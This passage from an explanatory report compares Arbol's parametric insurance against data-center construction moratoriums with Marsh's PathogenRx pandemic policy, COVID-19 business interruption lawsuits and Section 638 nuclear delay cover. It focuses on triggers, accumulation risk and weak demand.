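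Arbol has no such influence over the governments whose actions it insures against. A county that extends a moratorium from 80 days to 100 can trigger a $40 million payment without spending anything. Arbol can't order the county to finish its study sooner, so it can only charge more the next year or stop selling coverage there.

### PathogenRx before COVID-19

In May 2018 the broker Marsh launched PathogenRx, an epidemic policy for US businesses and their operations abroad. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, underwrote it, and the epidemic modeling company Metabiota helped develop it. Insurance Journal reported that buyers could choose which expenses, places, diseases and months to cover.

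The policy could use Metabiota's Pathogen Sentiment Index as a trigger. Metabiota (2018) described the index as a tool for estimating public fear and changes in behavior during an outbreak. It combined data on past outbreaks with a score for how consumers felt about each disease. Measuring fear made sense for a hotel, because guests may cancel before anyone in the city falls ill. But if a governor closed restaurants while the index was still below the policy's threshold, a restaurant owner might receive nothing.

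Artemis' *Marsh, Munich Re & Metabiota launch parametric pandemic insurance* describes the trigger as parametric, while Marsh's fact sheet says the policy provides "indemnity protection." Both could be right if the index determined whether the policy applied and the buyer then had to show its loss. Such a policy would pay more slowly than Arbol's but would be less likely to pay more than the buyer lost.

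The companies don't appear to have published sales figures, but accounts from 2020 suggest that almost nobody had bought PathogenRx when COVID-19 arrived. A finance director would have had to pay every year for protection against something their company had probably never experienced. Marsh also says on its product page that businesses had no way to measure their potential loss, which would make it hard to decide how much cover to buy.

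Some organizations did buy other pandemic cover. The Wimbledon tennis tournament started buying it after the SARS outbreak of 2003. It reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years and collected about $142 million when it canceled in 2020. The insurance data company Verisk says interest in parametric cover after a large uninsured loss usually "fizzles quickly" because people in the industry have short memories. Wimbledon was unusual because it kept paying long after most companies had stopped worrying about SARS.

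Marsh was still promoting PathogenRx in 2020. Its page cited an early March forecast that the outbreak could reduce global growth by half a percentage point. World output instead fell by about 3% that year. An insurer that used the forecast to estimate its claims would have greatly underestimated them.

### Why ordinary policies did not cover closure orders

Most businesses that closed in 2020 had only ordinary business interruption insurance, which replaces income lost after damage to property. Thousands asked their insurers to pay anyway, and the University of Pennsylvania's law school counted more than 2,000 lawsuits.

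The typical policy required "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. Restaurant owners argued that they had physically lost their dining rooms because the government had forbidden customers to enter. Most courts disagreed, since the rooms and tables were unharmed. These courts also noted that the policies paid only until the owner had repaired or replaced the property, and there was nothing to repair. Many policies also had a virus exclusion, which insurers had introduced after SARS.

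Insurers won well over 80% of the early rulings on motions to dismiss in federal court, and nearly all the federal appeals. By the end of 2024 they had also won in more than a dozen state supreme courts, including those of New York, California, Ohio and Pennsylvania, but Vermont's supreme court let a shipbuilder's case continue in 2022.

In December 2024, North Carolina's supreme court ruled for a group of restaurants whose policies had no virus exclusion, holding that "direct physical loss" could include losing the use of property because of a government order. A developer under a moratorium like Chatham County's might try the same argument against its construction insurer. Its case would be weaker, because the restaurants lost the use of existing buildings, while a developer waiting for permits may have nothing on the site to insure. Construction insurers can also explicitly exclude losses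 from such orders.

The lawsuits show that shared wording can add to the accumulation problem. Thousands of policies used nearly identical clauses, so one state supreme court ruling could decide hundreds of claims. Arbol adapts its terms to each project, which should reduce this risk. If its New York policies had all used the same definition of a covered action, a single ruling on the governor's permit pause could have decided every claim in the state.

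### What insurers concluded about closures everywhere

An insurer can usually pay for a hurricane in Florida with premiums from customers in places the storm didn't reach. But in spring 2020, pandemic closures hit businesses in most places at once. In April, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, estimated that closures were costing businesses with up to 100 employees $255 billion to $431 billion a month. US home, auto and business insurers had about $800 billion of capital to cover all kinds of claims. Covering those small businesses' losses alone would have used it up in two to three months.

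The Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, similarly estimated that insurers would need about 150 years of business interruption premiums to cover the world's lost output in 2020. Both groups had an interest in arguing that their members shouldn't have to pay, but the industry couldn't have covered the losses even if they were much smaller than estimated.

Insurers concluded that they could not cover closures across a whole economy unless governments took most of the risk. A 2020 bill in Congress would have created a federal program like the one for terrorism insurance, but it did not pass. Many insurers and reinsurers added broader exclusions for infectious disease.

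Insurers still sell some pandemic cover. In February 2026, Munich Re's specialty insurance business launched a consortium that sells parametric cover for epidemics and pandemics. One possible trigger is a World Health Organization report of a new outbreak, according to Business Insurance's *Munich Re launches pandemic consortium* (2026). An insurer can sell such cover safely if it limits the total it could owe, but then only a small share of businesses can get it.

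Arbol's backers can set such a limit more easily than business interruption insurers could in 2020, because each policy pays a known sum. If an insurer sells 20 of the example policies and each can pay only once, it would owe at most $800 million, even if every state adopted a moratorium. That is still far more than the $72 million in premiums it collects in the earlier example.

### How the three kinds of cover compare

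| | Section 638 | PathogenRx | Arbol's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Late NRC review, NRC hearing or lawsuit that delays full power | Outbreak measure, such as an index of public fear | Covered government action that outlasts the waiting period |
| Payment | Part or all of eligible costs, up to a limit | Probably the buyer's loss, up to a limit | Fixed sum |
| Who bears the risk | The US Treasury, after an upfront contribution | Munich Re | An insurer not publicly named |
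| Demand before the event | No applicants by late 2014 | Almost no reported buyers | Strong reported interest, no reported sales |
| Many claims at once | At most six reactors, all under one regulator | Possible worldwide | Possible across a state, or nationwide under a federal law |

The failure of PathogenRx is a poor guide to demand for Arbol's policy. Buyers in 2018 could easily imagine that a pandemic would never affect them, but data center developers already know of other companies whose projects have stopped. Arbol probably finds it harder to work out which developers face the greatest risk than to persuade them that the risk exists.

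Reactor owners also knew about the risk, since their industry had complained about licensing delays for years, but they still didn't buy the cover. A developer worried about moratoriums might likewise decide that the policy costs too much, that it covers too few causes of delay, or that the money would be better spent on getting permits sooner.

The pandemic comparison also overstates how many claims Arbol's backers might face at once. Moratoriums have so far been local or statewide, and developers in most of the country could keep building data centers during the pauses in New York and Texas. An insurer with policies in many states would still have collected premiums from sites that neither pause affected. The risk would be more like a pandemic's if Congress passed a national moratorium, or if most of the governors elected in November imposed their promised moratoriums within the same few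 months.

In both cases, a business has the most reason to buy cover just after a disaster, when insurers are least willing to sell it. After its 2020 payout, Wimbledon reportedly could not get pandemic cover for the following year. New York developers were in a similar position when Arbol launched its policy during the state's permit pause.
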